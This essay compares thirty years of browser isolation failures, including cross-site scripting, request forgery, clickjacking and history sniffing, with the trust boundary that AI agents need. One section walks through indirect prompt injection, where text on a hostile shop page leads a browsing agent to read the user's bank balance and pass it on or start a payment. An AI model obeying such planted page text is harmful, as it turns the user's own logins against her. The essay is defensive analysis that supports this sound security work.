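# What decades of browser isolation failures forecast for AI agent trust boundaries

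## Web origins, AI agents and what counts as a mature boundary

A web browser fetches pages from many authors, some of them hostile, and runs their programs, often while the user is logged in to a bank's or employer's site. Since the mid-1990s, browser makers have tried to keep one website from reading or acting on another, mainly through a rule called the same-origin policy. For three decades, researchers have published ways around this rule, and browser makers have repaired it.

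AI agents have revived the problem. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by reading content and using tools. Many agents can browse the web, where they read strangers' pages while holding their user's logins, so they need a boundary between the content they read and the authority those logins give them. The dates in the browser record can provide a first estimate of how long that boundary will take to mature.

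One example can explain both technologies. A user is logged in to her bank in one browser tab and has a shop she knows nothing about open in another.

### Origins and sites

Browsers decide which pieces of content belong together by grouping their addresses into origins. An origin is the combination of scheme (http, or its encrypted version https), host name and port (a number that identifies one service on a machine). Two addresses share an origin only if all three match. In *The Web Origin Concept*, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Barth (2011) explains that treating every address as a separate zone would be too cumbersome, because a web application usually consists of many addresses working together.

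Some later defences use a coarser unit, the site, which is the scheme plus the registered domain. IETF's *Cookies* (2021), a draft of the standard for browser cookies, defines a registered domain as the part of the name that a public registry controls, such as "com" or "co.uk", plus the label immediately to its left.

| First address | Second address | Same origin? | Same site? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
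| `https://bank.example/accounts` | `https://bank.example/help` | Yes | Yes | Only the path differs |
| `https://bank.example/` | `https://bank.example:443/` | Yes | Yes | 443 is the default port for https |
| `https://bank.example/` | `https://bank.example:8443/` | No | Yes | Different port |
| `https://bank.example/` | `https://www.bank.example/` | No | Yes | Different host name |
| `https://bank.example/` | `http://bank.example/` | No | No | Different scheme |
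| `https://bank.example/` | `https://shop.example/` | No | No | Different host name and registered domain |

The scheme matters because an attacker on the same network can alter an unencrypted page on its way to the user. If the http and https versions of the bank's site shared an origin, the altered page could access the encrypted one. The full host name matters because one organisation may host people who should not trust each other. Barth's example is a university that keeps student home pages on its main host and its grading system on another. The separate host names stop student pages from accessing the grading system, but student pages can still access each other because their addresses differ only in the path. Barth concedes that how much one origin covers is partly an accident of history.

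Barth also advises against isolating by registered domain. Human custom determines where a registry's control ends, and browsers have to look it up in lists that go out of date and vary between products.

### What the policy forbids and what it always allowed

A hostile shop could put a script in its page. The same-origin policy forbids that script from reading the bank's page in the other tab. If the script requests the bank's account page over the network, the browser withholds the reply. The bank can let particular origins read particular data, but the browser refuses by default.

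The shop's page can still link to the bank, embed images, style sheets and scripts from other origins, and send requests to them, for instance by submitting a form. It can also display another origin's page inside a frame, unless that origin blocks this. Microsoft's *Same Origin Policy Part 2* counts following a link as a form of writing to another origin, and a link's address can carry data. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards, explains in its *Same Origin Policy* that browsers are lenient because, if they banned sending between origins, each origin could link only to itself and there would be no web.

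Embedding also creates risks. A page can read the height and width of an image it displays from another origin, which can be enough to leak a fact about the user. A script from another origin runs with the full privileges of the page that embeds it, so a bank that loads another company's script trusts that company with everything on the page.

Sending requests is more dangerous because of cookies. When the user logs in, the bank's server gives her browser a login cookie, a short piece of text that the browser attaches to later requests to the bank to identify her. Traditionally, the browser attached the cookie no matter which page had caused the request, so a request from the shop's page to the bank could carry it. The shop can't read the cookie or the bank's reply, but the bank may carry out the request as if the user had made it. Security engineers call this flaw cross-site request forgery.

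The December 2025 draft of the cookie standard, IETF's *Cookies* (2025), traces the flaw to ambient authority, meaning permission that applies automatically to whatever a program does. The shop supplies the address that picks the request's target, and the user's browser adds the cookie that proves the right to use it. The draft suggests putting the secret in the address instead, so that nobody can name a resource without already holding the right to use it, but it does not present this as a complete solution.

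Cookies also follow looser boundaries than scripts do. They predate the modern idea of an origin, and if a service on one port of a host can read a cookie, a service on another port can read it too. Barth lists such mismatches between boundaries as a source of vulnerabilities.

The same-origin policy is much better at stopping other sites from reading a user's bank pages than at stopping them from sending requests that the bank will act on. Browser makers accepted this imbalance because removing it would have broken links.

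### How the rule arrived

Brendan Eich, a programmer at Netscape, wrote the first version of JavaScript in ten days in May 1995. Netscape first released it to the public that September, in a test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. In *The Same-Origin Saga*, Eich (2012) recalls creating the same-origin policy "under duress" for Navigator 2, 3 and 4.

The release history suggests that the duress came from the repeated discovery of security holes. *Security Holes and Security Hobbles*, part of a JavaScript manual written while Navigator 3.0 was current, describes Netscape's first approach as finding holes one at a time and restricting the language just enough to close each. Holes in version 2.0 let a page learn a visitor's browsing history or the layout of files on the visitor's disk. Version 2.0.1 closed many of them and added a switch to turn JavaScript off. Weinstein (1996), writing from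 Netscape to a security mailing list on the evening of 13 March, announced that a version with such a switch had gone up a few hours earlier. People found new holes almost at once.

Netscape then changed its approach in version 2.0.2, barring scripts from reading the contents of any window from a different server. This closed a whole class of holes, including undiscovered ones. The release's readme file (Netscape, 1996), dated 29 April 1996, mentions only "new security and privacy enhancements".

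Accounts often place the same-origin policy in 1995, and a later Netscape manual, *JavaScript Security*, dates the restriction to version 2.0. The release-by-release account is more detailed and closer to the events, so scripting probably arrived in 1995 and the general rule in the spring of 1996. Eich adds that the single precise policy later split into several variations, and W3C states that there is no single same-origin policy.

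### The same two tabs with an agent

Now the user installs an agent and asks it whether she can afford a coat in the shop. Products differ in detail, but the steps run roughly like this:

1. The software around the model adds her request to the model's context, the running text that the model takes as input. The context already holds the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model produces a next action, such as opening the shop's page.
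3. The software carries out the action in her browser, with her cookies, and adds the text of the page to the context.
4. The model takes the longer context as input and produces another action, such as opening the bank's page. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer.

After two rounds, the context holds her request, the shop's text and her bank balance in one sequence. The browser kept the two pages in separate origins, and no script crossed between them. The agent combined their contents, much as the user could by copying a figure from one tab to the other. The same-origin policy restricts pages but has never restricted the user, and it doesn't restrict an agent that works through her browser either.

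The model may treat some of the shop's text as instructions, a problem called prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison gave it that name in September 2022, when the typical case was a user whose typed input overrode an application's hidden instructions. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the text comes from a third party, such as the author of a web page. This is the form that threatens the user who has the shop and her bank open in two tabs. If it works, the agent could open her bank's page and pass the balance to the shop, or start a payment. In an ordinary browser, the hostile shop could send requests to the bank but could not read the replies, whereas through an agent it might do both.

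*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, describes the basic failure with tools in the same terms, as the agent treating what a tool returns as trusted instruction. The survey counts the boundary between an agent and its tools as one of five that an agent system has to hold. The others are between the agent and its user, between its decisions and their execution, between one agent and another, and between the whole system and its environment.

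A browser decides how much power to give a piece of content partly from its declared type, a safeguard that agents lack. An image cannot access anything else in its origin, while a web page and its scripts can access all of it. A site that hosts strangers' uploads can therefore make them fairly safe by serving them as images. Cross-site scripting occurs when a stranger's text runs as code inside a trusted page. The distinction between code and inert content is much weaker for a language model. A product review and a command are both text, and Jing and colleagues cite attacks in which pictures carried the instructions.

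### Three dates for a mature boundary

Comparing the two histories requires a definition of "mature" based on facts that readers can look up. Three dates are enough for each class of flaw: when someone first described it publicly, when a defence first shipped, and when a structural defence was on by default. The time to first defence is the number of years from the first date to the second, and the time to default is the number from the first to the third.

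A structural defence is a limit that code enforces from outside the component exposed to hostile content. The same-origin policy is one, because the browser checks the origin regardless of what the script contains. A probabilistic defence makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. Examples include training a model to ignore instructions in web pages and using a classifier to screen pages for suspicious text. Either kind can set the date of first defence, but only a structural defence can set the date of default. To do so, it must be on in a browser or agent that most people use, without any action by users or websites.

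The Navigator releases show why it makes sense to be strict about the last date. Patches for single holes did not last, and a general rule closed the whole class of holes. Jing and colleagues find the same idea behind much recent work on agents, that safety improves when the system enforces its boundaries structurally instead of relying on instructions in the prompt. That is their reading of a young literature, so the browser precedent is useful as separate support.

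In the first case, scripts that read across servers, the time to default was under eight months. Nobody could have described the flaw in public before the test version of September 1995, and the more widely used of the two main browsers had shipped the general rule by about the end of April 1996. For indirect prompt injection, the time to default is counted from February 2023 and had already reached three years and ten months by December 2026.

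These dates do not measure how often a default defence fails, so a boundary can be mature in this sense and still fail. A stricter test that required incidents to stop would be worse, because it would count flaws in other parts of the browser against the boundary. On 17 May 1996, 18 days after the date on the 2.0.2 readme, Ed Felten of Princeton University reported that a Java applet (a small program embedded in a page and written in a different language from JavaScript) could run arbitrary machine code under the new version. Riddle (1996), in *Java/Netscape hole from Princeton team*, passed on the warning with the remark "Yet another Java hole, if anyone's counting." The flaw was serious, but it was in a different part of the browser, and the rule for scripts remained in place.

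*Security Holes and Security Hobbles* reports that JavaScript then went a long time without new security holes, until a new one in an older, narrower restriction exposed visitors' email addresses. Anyone who had declared the problem solved in the meantime would have been wrong.

A clean record can also mean that few people have looked for flaws. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 3.0 had no history of JavaScript holes like Navigator's, and the manual attributes this to its being newer, less widely used and less scrutinized. But Internet Explorer lacked the cross-server rule, so a count of past incidents would have ranked it above Navigator, which had the rule. Incident counts can mislead in the same way for agents, because a product that few people trust with a bank login will be involved in few bank thefts, however weak its isolation is.

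## Browser bypasses that recurred, and when each was closed

Netscape's 1996 rule closed the first class of holes within eight months, but most later bypasses went around it. An attacker could insert text into the bank's page, borrow the user's login cookie, hide the bank's page under a harmless one, or infer a secret from the colour of a link. Several of these routes stayed open for more than twenty years, and some are still open in December 2026.

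### Text that runs as code

Suppose the bank's site has a search box, and the results page repeats the visitor's search text. If the bank's server copies that text into the page unchanged, a stranger who supplies the text can include a script, and the browser will run it. This flaw is called cross-site scripting. The same-origin policy doesn't stop it because the script arrives as part of the bank's page and so has the bank's origin, which lets it read and do whatever the page can.

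In mid-December 1999, security engineers at Microsoft began the research behind the first disclosure of cross-site scripting. They settled on that name on 17 January 2000, according to Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009). The CERT Coordination Center, Carnegie Mellon University's clearing house for security problems, and four US government bodies described the problem publicly in an advisory on 2 February 2000.

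Within hours, Shockro (2000), in *Fwd: CERT Advisory CA-2000-02*, forwarded the advisory to Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers published flaws, and asked whether the problem was more than an annoyance. CERT had already listed reasons for concern in the advisory. An injected script could read what a user typed into a form and send it to the attacker, reach servers inside a company's private network, and sometimes run again on later visits by altering a cookie. CERT had no reports of attacks yet.

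No single patch could fix cross-site scripting, because the flaw was in the websites. Microsoft's *Information on Cross-Site Scripting Security Vulnerability* (2000) attributes it to common web programming practices, not to a defect in any vendor's product. CERT reached the same conclusion and told users that their only strong protection was to turn scripting off, which would disable features they might need. Any other fix had to come from the people who wrote the pages.

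The flaw is older than February 2000, which is used here as a convenient starting date. CERT noted that discussion sites had long filtered scripts out of visitors' messages. In an October 2005 mailing-list exchange, Jeff Robertson, who managed web application security at Digital Insight, remembered the problem on web forums from about 1996, when it had no name. Counting from about 1996 would add about four years to every interval for this class.

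In 2002, Internet Explorer 6 Service Pack 1 added an early browser defence against injected scripts. Websites could mark a cookie "HttpOnly", which told the browser to hide it from scripts. This stopped an injected script from stealing the login cookie if developers had remembered to mark it, but the script could still misuse the page it was in. Microsoft's *No Cookies for You!* (2002) quotes Michael Howard, the company's security expert, calling the feature "an insurance policy" and not a cure.

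In July 2005, Klein's *DOM based Cross Site Scripting, or XSS of the Third Kind* described another form of cross-site scripting, which happens inside the browser. The bank's own script picks up text that an outsider controls, for example from the page's address, and writes it into the page as code. The bank's server may never handle the dangerous text, so a filter on the server can miss it. The Web Application Security Consortium's Bugtraq notice of the same title (2005), which announced the article, presented this as an overlooked variant.

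Three months later, a MySpace user called Samy used cross-site scripting to create one of the web's best-known worms. Code in his profile made each visitor add him as a friend and copied itself into the visitor's profile. Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* quotes him as saying he had 200 friend requests after eight hours, about 2,000 a few hours later, then 200,000, and finally a million. MySpace deleted his account.

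Samy's worm combined two flaws, as Stephen de Vries pointed out on a security mailing list on 13 October 2005. Script injection let the code in, and forged requests sent with each victim's login carried out its actions. CERT had warned in 2000 about injected text that acts on one user at a time, but Samy's code also spread from each victim's profile to the people who visited it, which is why the number of victims rose from hundreds to a million in about a day.

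Browser makers kept adding tools, but website developers still had to adopt them. Trusted Types, a feature aimed at Klein's form, lets a site tell the browser to reject plain text at the points where scripts could turn it into code. It first appeared in Chrome 83 on 19 May 2020, according to Web Platform DX's *Trusted types*, which tracks browser support. Safari added it in version 26, and Wang's *Intent to ship: Trusted Types* (2025) announced it for Firefox 148. The same Firefox release added a function that removes scripts from text before inserting it into a page. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) presents this function as a safer default, but developers must replace their old function calls with the new one to benefit from it.

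A page that uses none of these features is about as exposed to cross-site scripting as it would have been in 2000, so this class of vulnerability has been open for at least 26 years. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), an annual ranking by a US research organisation, puts cross-site scripting first, as did the previous year's ranking.

### Authority borrowed from the user

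In cross-site request forgery, an attacker gets the browser to send a request with the user's login cookie, without needing a script in the target site's page. The flaw was first described in 2000, though accounts usually date it to 2001, when it got its name. Digital Creations, the company behind the web application server Zope, came across it while investigating another security problem. Corbet (2000), in *The trouble with redirects*, described it on the technology news site LWN on 9 May 2000, using imagined victims whose brokerage accounts bought shares without their knowledge. Digital Creations had already shown that an attacker could use the flaw to delete a website on another company's server. Corbet warned that it would be hard to fix because it was "buried pretty deeply in the structure of the web".

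On the same day, Sitaker (2000), in *"ClientSideTrojan" bug*, told Bugtraq that this was a confused-deputy problem, an older computer security term for when a program, here the browser, holds some authority and uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Sitaker thought the lasting solution was to make knowledge of an address the only permission anyone needed, so that an attacker would gain nothing by tricking another person's browser. He also saw that this would not work on the web of 2000, because addresses leaked through server logs, proxies and the headers that browsers sent to the next site. A quarter of a century later, the cookie standard still recommended a version of the same idea.

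Peter W (2001) gave the attack its name in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, a June 2001 reply to John Percival, who had warned about forum software that let visitors post images. Peter W argued that the images were incidental to the real problem, which was that web applications were good at identifying users but bad at checking what those users intended. He concluded that the application under attack had to make the fix. He favoured putting a one-time code in each form, which another site could not know, though he regretted that this would sometimes break the browser's "back" button.

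Some websites had a fix early. About 13 months after the first public description, Percival listed affected forum programs and noted that later versions of one, vBulletin, were safe. Browsers took much longer. Researchers built proxies and browser extensions that removed login cookies from suspicious requests, but *SameSite Wiki* notes that their effect was limited because users had to install them. In March 2016, West (2016) told the working group for web protocols that Google planned to ship "same-site" cookies in about version 51 of Chrome. A website can ask the browser to withhold these cookies from requests started by other sites.

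Websites had to ask for this cookie protection too. Because developers who did nothing remained vulnerable, Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, later proposed protecting cookies without a label by default. Sites that needed the old behaviour would have to request it.

The change took most of a year to reach users. Chromium's *SameSite Updates* records tests on half the users of early versions from October 2019 and a limited release from 17 February 2020. On 3 April, Chromium withdrew the change to avoid breaking websites during the COVID-19 pandemic. It resumed the release on 14 July and set the target to 100% of users on 11 August 2020. The default therefore came 20 years and three months after the attack was first described, and 19 years after it was named.

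Firefox developers turned on the SameSite=Lax default in Firefox 96, after Chrome did, but reversed the change when websites broke and eventually marked the task as one they would not fix, according to *Enable sameSite=lax by default*, a Mozilla bug report opened by baku. A Mozilla employee added that there were no plans to try again in 2025. Safari doesn't have this default either, according to *SameSite vs CSRF tokens, does the cookie attribute replace the token*, an article by the security vendor CentralCSP. August 2020 is Chrome's date, and it counts because most people use Chrome.

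Even Chrome left a gap to avoid breaking some login systems. For the first two minutes after a cookie was set, Chrome still attached it to forms submitted from other sites. Frederik Braun of Mozilla, quoted by Willison (2024), explained that Firefox could not have shipped the default without a similar exception, and that such an exception left many of the attacks the default was supposed to prevent still possible. Mozilla worked instead on a different scheme for separating cookies.

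Request forgery remains common in software. It ranked third in MITRE's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, which is dated 11 December 2025 in a notice from the US cybersecurity agency (CISA, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, 2025). But MITRE counted no request forgery flaws in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, compared with seven for cross-site scripting. The browser default may have made many request forgery flaws harmless. Attacks could also be going unnoticed, because forged requests look like ordinary ones in a server's records.

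Clickjacking tricks the user into clicking a button on another site. The shop's page loads the bank's page in an invisible frame and puts a tempting button where the bank's "confirm" button is. When the user clicks it, the click goes to the bank's page instead. No script reads anything across the boundary, and the one-time codes that Peter W recommended don't stop the attack, because the request comes from the bank's own page.

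The public learned of clickjacking in September 2008, when the researchers Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman cancelled a talk about it. Dark Reading's *Disclosure of Major New Web 'Clickjacking' Threat Gets Deferred* (2008) reports that they did so because Adobe, the maker of the Flash plug-in, wanted time to prepare a patch. The delay lasted three weeks, until 7 October, when another researcher published a demonstration that controlled a user's webcam and Adobe released a workaround, according to Dark Reading's *Adobe releases Flash Player workaround to defend against clickjacking attack* (2008).

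Browser makers may have known of the flaw much earlier. In an interview with CGISecurity (2008), Grossman said that he and Hansen had discovered the technique about a year and a half before, and that people had since told him browser vendors had known of it since 2002. If this second-hand account is right, the flaw went without a defence for six years and got one within months of publicity.

Microsoft announced its defence against clickjacking on 27 January 2009. A website could now send a header, an extra line of instructions with a page, forbidding other sites to display the page in a frame. Lawrence (2009), in *IE8 Security Part VII*, hoped that other browsers would copy it, and they did. Giorgio Maone's NoScript, a Firefox extension, had included protection against clickjacking since October 2008. In *Clickjacking and CSRF*, Maone (2009) called Microsoft's header "the second and weakest"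 attempt, in reply to someone on a standards mailing list who had called it the first.

His complaint was reasonable, since the header protects only the sites that send it. Computerworld's *Researcher: IE8 clickjacking protection will have no impact* reports that Hansen expected it to do little good for this reason. Microsoft had considered an opt-out design, which would block frames unless a site allowed them. Microsoft's engineers recall in *Birth of a Security Feature* that the researchers they consulted found the opt-in design reasonable, because every opt-out version caused serious compatibility and usability problems. Microsoft's *Combating ClickJacking With X-Frame-Options* later acknowledged that both browsers and websites had to adopt the header before it did any good.

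Browsers still allow framing unless a site blocks it, so this class of bypass has been open for at least 18 years. Chrome's 2020 change to its cookie default removed much of the danger as a side effect, because a bank page framed by another site now usually loads without the login cookie and shows a logged-out screen. If that change counts as closure, the protective default took 12 years to arrive.

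### What a purple link gives away

Browsers have always shown visited links in a different colour. In the original design, if the user had been to the bank's site, a link to it appeared purple on any page, including the hostile shop's. A script on the shop's page could check the colour and, without accessing the bank's page, reveal that the user had an account worth attacking. Netscape knew that users would mind, because Navigator 2.0 had also leaked browsing history through a different flaw.

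Andrew Clover described the link version, called history sniffing, on Bugtraq in February 2002. Many people considered it a curiosity until 2010, when researchers caught well-known websites using it on their visitors. A separate investigation found that an advertising network had checked its visitors' histories against a list of more than 54,000 domains.

David Baron of Mozilla designed the first general fix in 2010, and the other major browsers adopted it. The browser still drew visited links in purple but reported the unvisited colour to any script that checked. It also restricted how pages could style visited links, because a page could otherwise detect them indirectly.

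Researchers found other ways to learn whether a user had visited a link. In 2011, a team at Carnegie Mellon University disguised links as puzzles that looked different depending on the user's history, so users revealed that history by solving them. In 2018, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, measured how long the browser took to draw a link. Browsers still drew visited links differently on the attacker's page, and each fix blocked only one way of detecting the difference.

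Google closed the visited-link leak in Chrome in 2025. *Making :visited more private* (Seevers, 2025) explains that Chrome had kept one list of visited links and used it to color links on every site. Since version 136, Chrome has also recorded the site where the user clicked each link. A link to the bank now turns purple only on sites where the user has clicked it before, so the hostile shop can't use the color to detect visits made from elsewhere. Chrome makes an exception for a site's links to its own pages, because the site can already tell which of them a user has visited.

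Seevers called Chrome the first major browser to make these attacks obsolete. She said earlier defences had slowed the attacks but not eliminated them. The first defence took about eight years to arrive, and protection by default took about 23.

### One name, two machines

The same-origin policy compares domain names, which the domain name system (DNS) translates into the addresses of machines. The owner of a name decides which machine it points to. In DNS rebinding, an attacker points the name to another machine while the user has the attacker's page open. The browser still treats the page and the new machine as a single origin because the name hasn't changed. The page's requests can now reach the router in the user's home or a server on an office network, and such machines often trust any request from inside the network.

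Princeton researchers described DNS rebinding in 1996, using Java applets. The first fixes came that year and made Java keep using the first address it looked up for a site. Browsers later did something similar for ordinary scripts, but they couldn't keep an address forever because legitimate websites also move between machines. Attackers exploited the cases where browsers accepted a new address.

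In 2025, Chrome began asking for the user's permission before a public website could connect to devices on the local network. The change does nothing about domain names, but it protects the devices an attacker would most like to reach. Chrome blocks the connection until the user agrees, so this counts as a default defence, about 29 years after the attack was first described. It is weaker than a partitioned list of links because it depends on users refusing requests that make no sense to them.

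### Helpers with rules of their own

For its first two decades, the web depended on plug-ins that ran inside the browser but were not bound by its same-origin policy. Java applets and Flash films had their own network access and their own rules about which sites could communicate, so a plug-in could make a browser unsafe even if the browser applied its policy perfectly. Two examples are the Java hole that Felten reported in May 1996 and the webcam demonstration of 2008. Adobe had to issue the workaround for the webcam attack, although Dark Reading noted that the cause was the way browsers and the web work.

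Browser makers eventually solved the plug-in problem by removing support for plug-ins. In 2015, Chrome dropped the interface that Java applets needed, and Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020. By then, browsers could play video and run demanding programs without plug-ins, and few sites lost anything essential.

Browser extensions remain an open bypass. Extensions are small programs that users add to the browser, for example to block advertisements or fill in passwords, and many need to read every page the user visits. The user grants this permission deliberately, so the browser cannot use a rule about origins to distinguish useful extensions from harmful ones. If an extension also accepts instructions from web pages without checking them, a hostile page can use the extension's access.

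### Exceptions that websites request

Browser makers provided some crossings as exceptions because websites needed them. A company may want pages on two of its host names to share data. The oldest way to do this, a setting called `document.domain`, lets each page declare that it belongs to their common parent domain, and the browser then treats them as one origin. Any other page under that parent can make the same declaration. If the university in Barth's example used this setting on its grading system, a student with a page on a sibling host could gain access to the grading pages. Google announced in 2022 that Chrome would stop supporting the setting by default.

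Newer exceptions are more precise, but they fail when a website uses them carelessly. A server can list the origins that may read its replies, or use a wildcard to allow all of them. Browsers reject the wildcard for requests that carry login cookies, but some servers approve whichever origin sends the request, which can let any site read a logged-in user's data. Pages can also send each other messages. The browser labels each message with the sender's origin, and the receiving page has to check that label before acting on the message. If its developers leave out the check, the page will act on messages from any origin.

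These exceptions have no discovery date and will probably never be closed. A browser can make the safe choice easy, but it can't determine whether a bank meant to share its data with a particular partner.

### Errors in the check itself

Sometimes the browser applies its own rule wrongly. This can allow universal cross-site scripting, in which an attacker uses a flaw in the browser to run code in any website's pages, no matter how well the site is written.

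A recent error in the same-origin check affected WebKit, Safari's browser engine. Apple's *About the security content of Background Security Improvements for iOS 26.3.1* (2026) reports that a malicious page might have bypassed the same-origin policy through the Navigation API, a set of functions for moving between pages. Apple credited Thomas Espach with finding the flaw and fixed it on 17 March 2026 by checking the input more strictly. The notice mentions no attacks. AppleInsider's *Apple's latest Background Security Improvement targets a WebKit flaw* (2026) explains that the fix came in a type of small update that Apple can send out between regular releases.

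A browser bypass threatens every website, but the browser's maker can fix it for all its users without any website's help. Each cross-site scripting flaw affects only one site, but no single company can fix them all. This helps explain why browser bypasses are usually fixed faster, even though they are more alarming. New bypasses keep appearing because browsers keep adding features, and each feature needs its own checks. Engineers were still adding checks to enforce the same-origin rule thirty years after it was first introduced.

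### The intervals

The table gives dates for the classes that have a clear first description. "First defence" means the first one built into a browser. Websites and add-ons sometimes had defences earlier, as with vBulletin and NoScript, but these protected only their own users. Times for open classes run to December 2026.

| Class | First public description | First defence in a browser | Time to first defence | Default defence | Time to default |
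|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts reading pages from other servers | September 1995 at the earliest | March 1996, Navigator 2.0.1 | Up to 6 months | April 1996, Navigator 2.0.2 | Under 8 months |
| DNS rebinding | 1996 | 1996, fixed addresses in Java | Under 1 year | 2025, Chrome | About 29 years |
| Cross-site scripting | February 2000 | 2002, hidden cookies (opt-in) | Under 3 years | None | At least 26 years |
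| Cross-site request forgery | May 2000 | 2016, same-site cookies (opt-in) | 16 years | August 2020, Chrome | 20 years |
| History sniffing | February 2002 | 2010, restricted link styles | 8 years | April 2025, Chrome | 23 years |
| Client-side cross-site scripting | July 2005 | May 2020, Trusted Types (opt-in) | Up to 15 years | None | At least 21 years |
| Clickjacking | September 2008 | January 2009, framing header (opt-in) | 4 months | None | At least 18 years |

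The 15-year figure for client-side cross-site scripting is an upper limit, because hidden cookies and more general script policies already gave some protection.

A quick first defence against a bypass did not lead to quick protection by default. Clickjacking had a defence in four months, but browsers still don't block framing by default. Request forgery had no browser defence for 16 years, then got a default one just four years later. The median time to a first defence is under three years. The median time to a default would be 21 years even if browser makers closed all the open classes of bypass tomorrow.

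The choice of classes raises that median, because the table lists flaws that people remember for recurring. Netscape closed many unnamed holes in early 1996, and including them would make the median much shorter. Counting every error like Apple's as a separate class would shorten it further. The table is a fair guide to how long recurring flaws last, but it is a poor basis for predicting how long a newly discovered flaw will last, when nobody yet knows whether it will recur.

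Cross-site scripting has two rows, although some engineers would count it as one class. Merging the rows barely changes the median, but it leaves only six cases. Those cases are not independent, because the same few browser teams handled all of them and a single change to cookies in 2020 helped against both request forgery and clickjacking.

Other choices make the times look shorter. Each time runs from a public description of the bypass until one widely used browser has a default defense. This leaves out earlier years in which message-board operators dealt privately with injected scripts, or in which browser vendors may have known about clickjacking. If every major browser had to have a default defense, request forgery would still count as open.

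## How websites adopted the defences, measured at scale

For four of the seven classes of bypass, the first browser defence did nothing until a website enabled it. The year such a defence shipped is therefore a poor guide to how many users it protected. Several research teams have since counted the websites that enabled these defences, and some have also counted the remaining flaws.

### Twenty years of archived pages

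*How the Web Tangled Itself* (Stock, Johns and colleagues, 2017) covers the longest period of these studies, from 1997 to 2016. It draws on the Internet Archive, which has saved copies of web pages since 1996. Most of the code that ran on websites' servers in those years is lost, but the archive kept what each site sent to the browser, including its scripts and headers. For each year, the team took the 500 most important sites, loaded the first working copy of each and followed its links one level down. Gaps in the archive reduced this to an average of 422 domains a year, with 659,710 pages in all.

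To find client-side cross-site scripting, the team opened the pages in a modified browser that tracked text an outsider could control and flagged any path by which a script might run that text as code. Software then generated a test for each flagged path and checked whether the test code ran. Some tests needed a page address that the archive had never saved, so the researchers also read the code behind one flagged path on each of the 427 domains where no test had succeeded. They confirmed a flaw on 142 of these domains.

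The results are lower bounds. The archive's crawler can't log in, so the study has no account pages, the ones most worth attacking. The team tested with a current version of Chrome, which neutralises some text in page addresses that Internet Explorer didn't, so the test would have missed some flaws that were exploitable at the time. The study also couldn't test for flaws in server code, because they left no trace in the archive.

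The researchers found client-side scripting flaws even on pages from 1997, eight years before Klein described this class of flaw. The share of vulnerable domains rose from 2003, as sites began to rely on heavier scripts. It stayed at about 12% to 14% from 2007 to 2012 and was about 8% in 2016, a drop of about twenty sites among some 420 domains. The team ran every year's pages in the same browser, so new browser protections can't explain the drop. Either the sites' own code improved or the mix of leading sites changed.

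Optional checks did not become more common. By 2016, 48% of the domains received messages from other pages, and 26% had at least one receiver that never checked the sender's origin. So more than half of the sites that received messages skipped the check somewhere, compared with under a quarter in 2010. A missing check often creates no vulnerability, because many messages carry nothing an attacker could use. Stock and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 13 of 136 distinct receivers led to a vulnerability.

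### What a security header says about a site

In the same archive, 20% of the sites sent Microsoft's optional framing header two years after all three major browsers supported it, and 53% did by 2016. Content Security Policy, an optional header that tells the browser which scripts may run on a site's pages, had been available in all three browsers since 2012, but under 10% of the sites had one by 2016. A developer can add the framing header to a single page at risk of clickjacking, whereas a script policy has to cover the whole site to be much use. Most older sites would need substantial code changes to run under a strict one.

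The team found that sites that hid cookies from scripts were more likely to have a client-side scripting flaw than sites with none of these protections, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. In 2011, the year with the most vulnerable sites, sites with hidden cookies had about 10% more code than average, which might explain a little of the difference. Some developers may also have thought that hiding the cookie had solved the problem.

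The team found no client-side scripting flaws among sites that sent the framing header in the first two years of the comparison, or among those that sent a header requiring browsers to use encryption. Neither header prevents such flaws, so the most likely explanation is that careful teams adopted them first, which can make a new defence look very effective. As more sites adopted the headers, the flaw rate among adopters rose to match that of other sites. No site with a script policy had a flaw, even though the archive had renamed the policy headers, which disabled them during the tests.

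### Script policies that blocked little

Counting headers also doesn't show whether the policies in them work. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo et al., 2016) examined the Content Security Policies in a Google search index of about 106 billion pages. It found policies on roughly 1.7 million hosts, but a million of these belonged to five e-commerce applications. There were 26,011 distinct policies, and the team could bypass 94.72% of them automatically. Of the hosts with a policy, 99.34% got no protection from it against cross-site scripting.

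Most of these policies failed because sites had switched off the main protection. Among policies meant to restrict scripts, 87.63% still let the browser run any script written directly into the page, which is the usual form of an injected script. Sites often need this permission because their own pages contain many scripts written this way, and removing them means rewriting the pages.

Stricter policies fared only a little better. The team found 2,437 policies without an obvious hole and could still bypass 51.05% of them, mostly because a policy trusted another company's host that an attacker could misuse. The median policy trusted 12 hosts, and the team could bypass 94.8% of the policies with lists that long. A site's developers can't realistically vouch for everything that a dozen other companies serve. The researchers, all at Google, concluded that lists of trusted hosts were unworkable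 and proposed that sites instead mark each of their own scripts with a one-time code.

In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues followed 10,000 highly ranked domains through the Internet Archive and described a long struggle to deploy these policies. Many sites began in a trial mode, in which the browser reports forbidden scripts but still runs them. A later summary in *Fetch Me If You Can* (Bernardo, Ploner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 56% of these sites never left trial mode. Even some apparently secure policies listed hosts whose registration had lapsed or whose names were misspelled, so a stranger could register the name and become a trusted source.

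### Patches that sites left uninstalled

Websites also inherit flaws from the script libraries they use. A library's maintainers can publish a fix, but each site usually has to install it. *A Longitudinal Study of Vulnerable Client-side Resources and Web Developers' Updating Behaviors* (Lim, Kwon and Kim, 2023) measured how long sites took to do so by collecting the front pages of a fixed list of a million popular sites every week from March 2018 to February 2022. About 782,000 sites responded in a typical week, which gave 157.2 million pages over the whole period.

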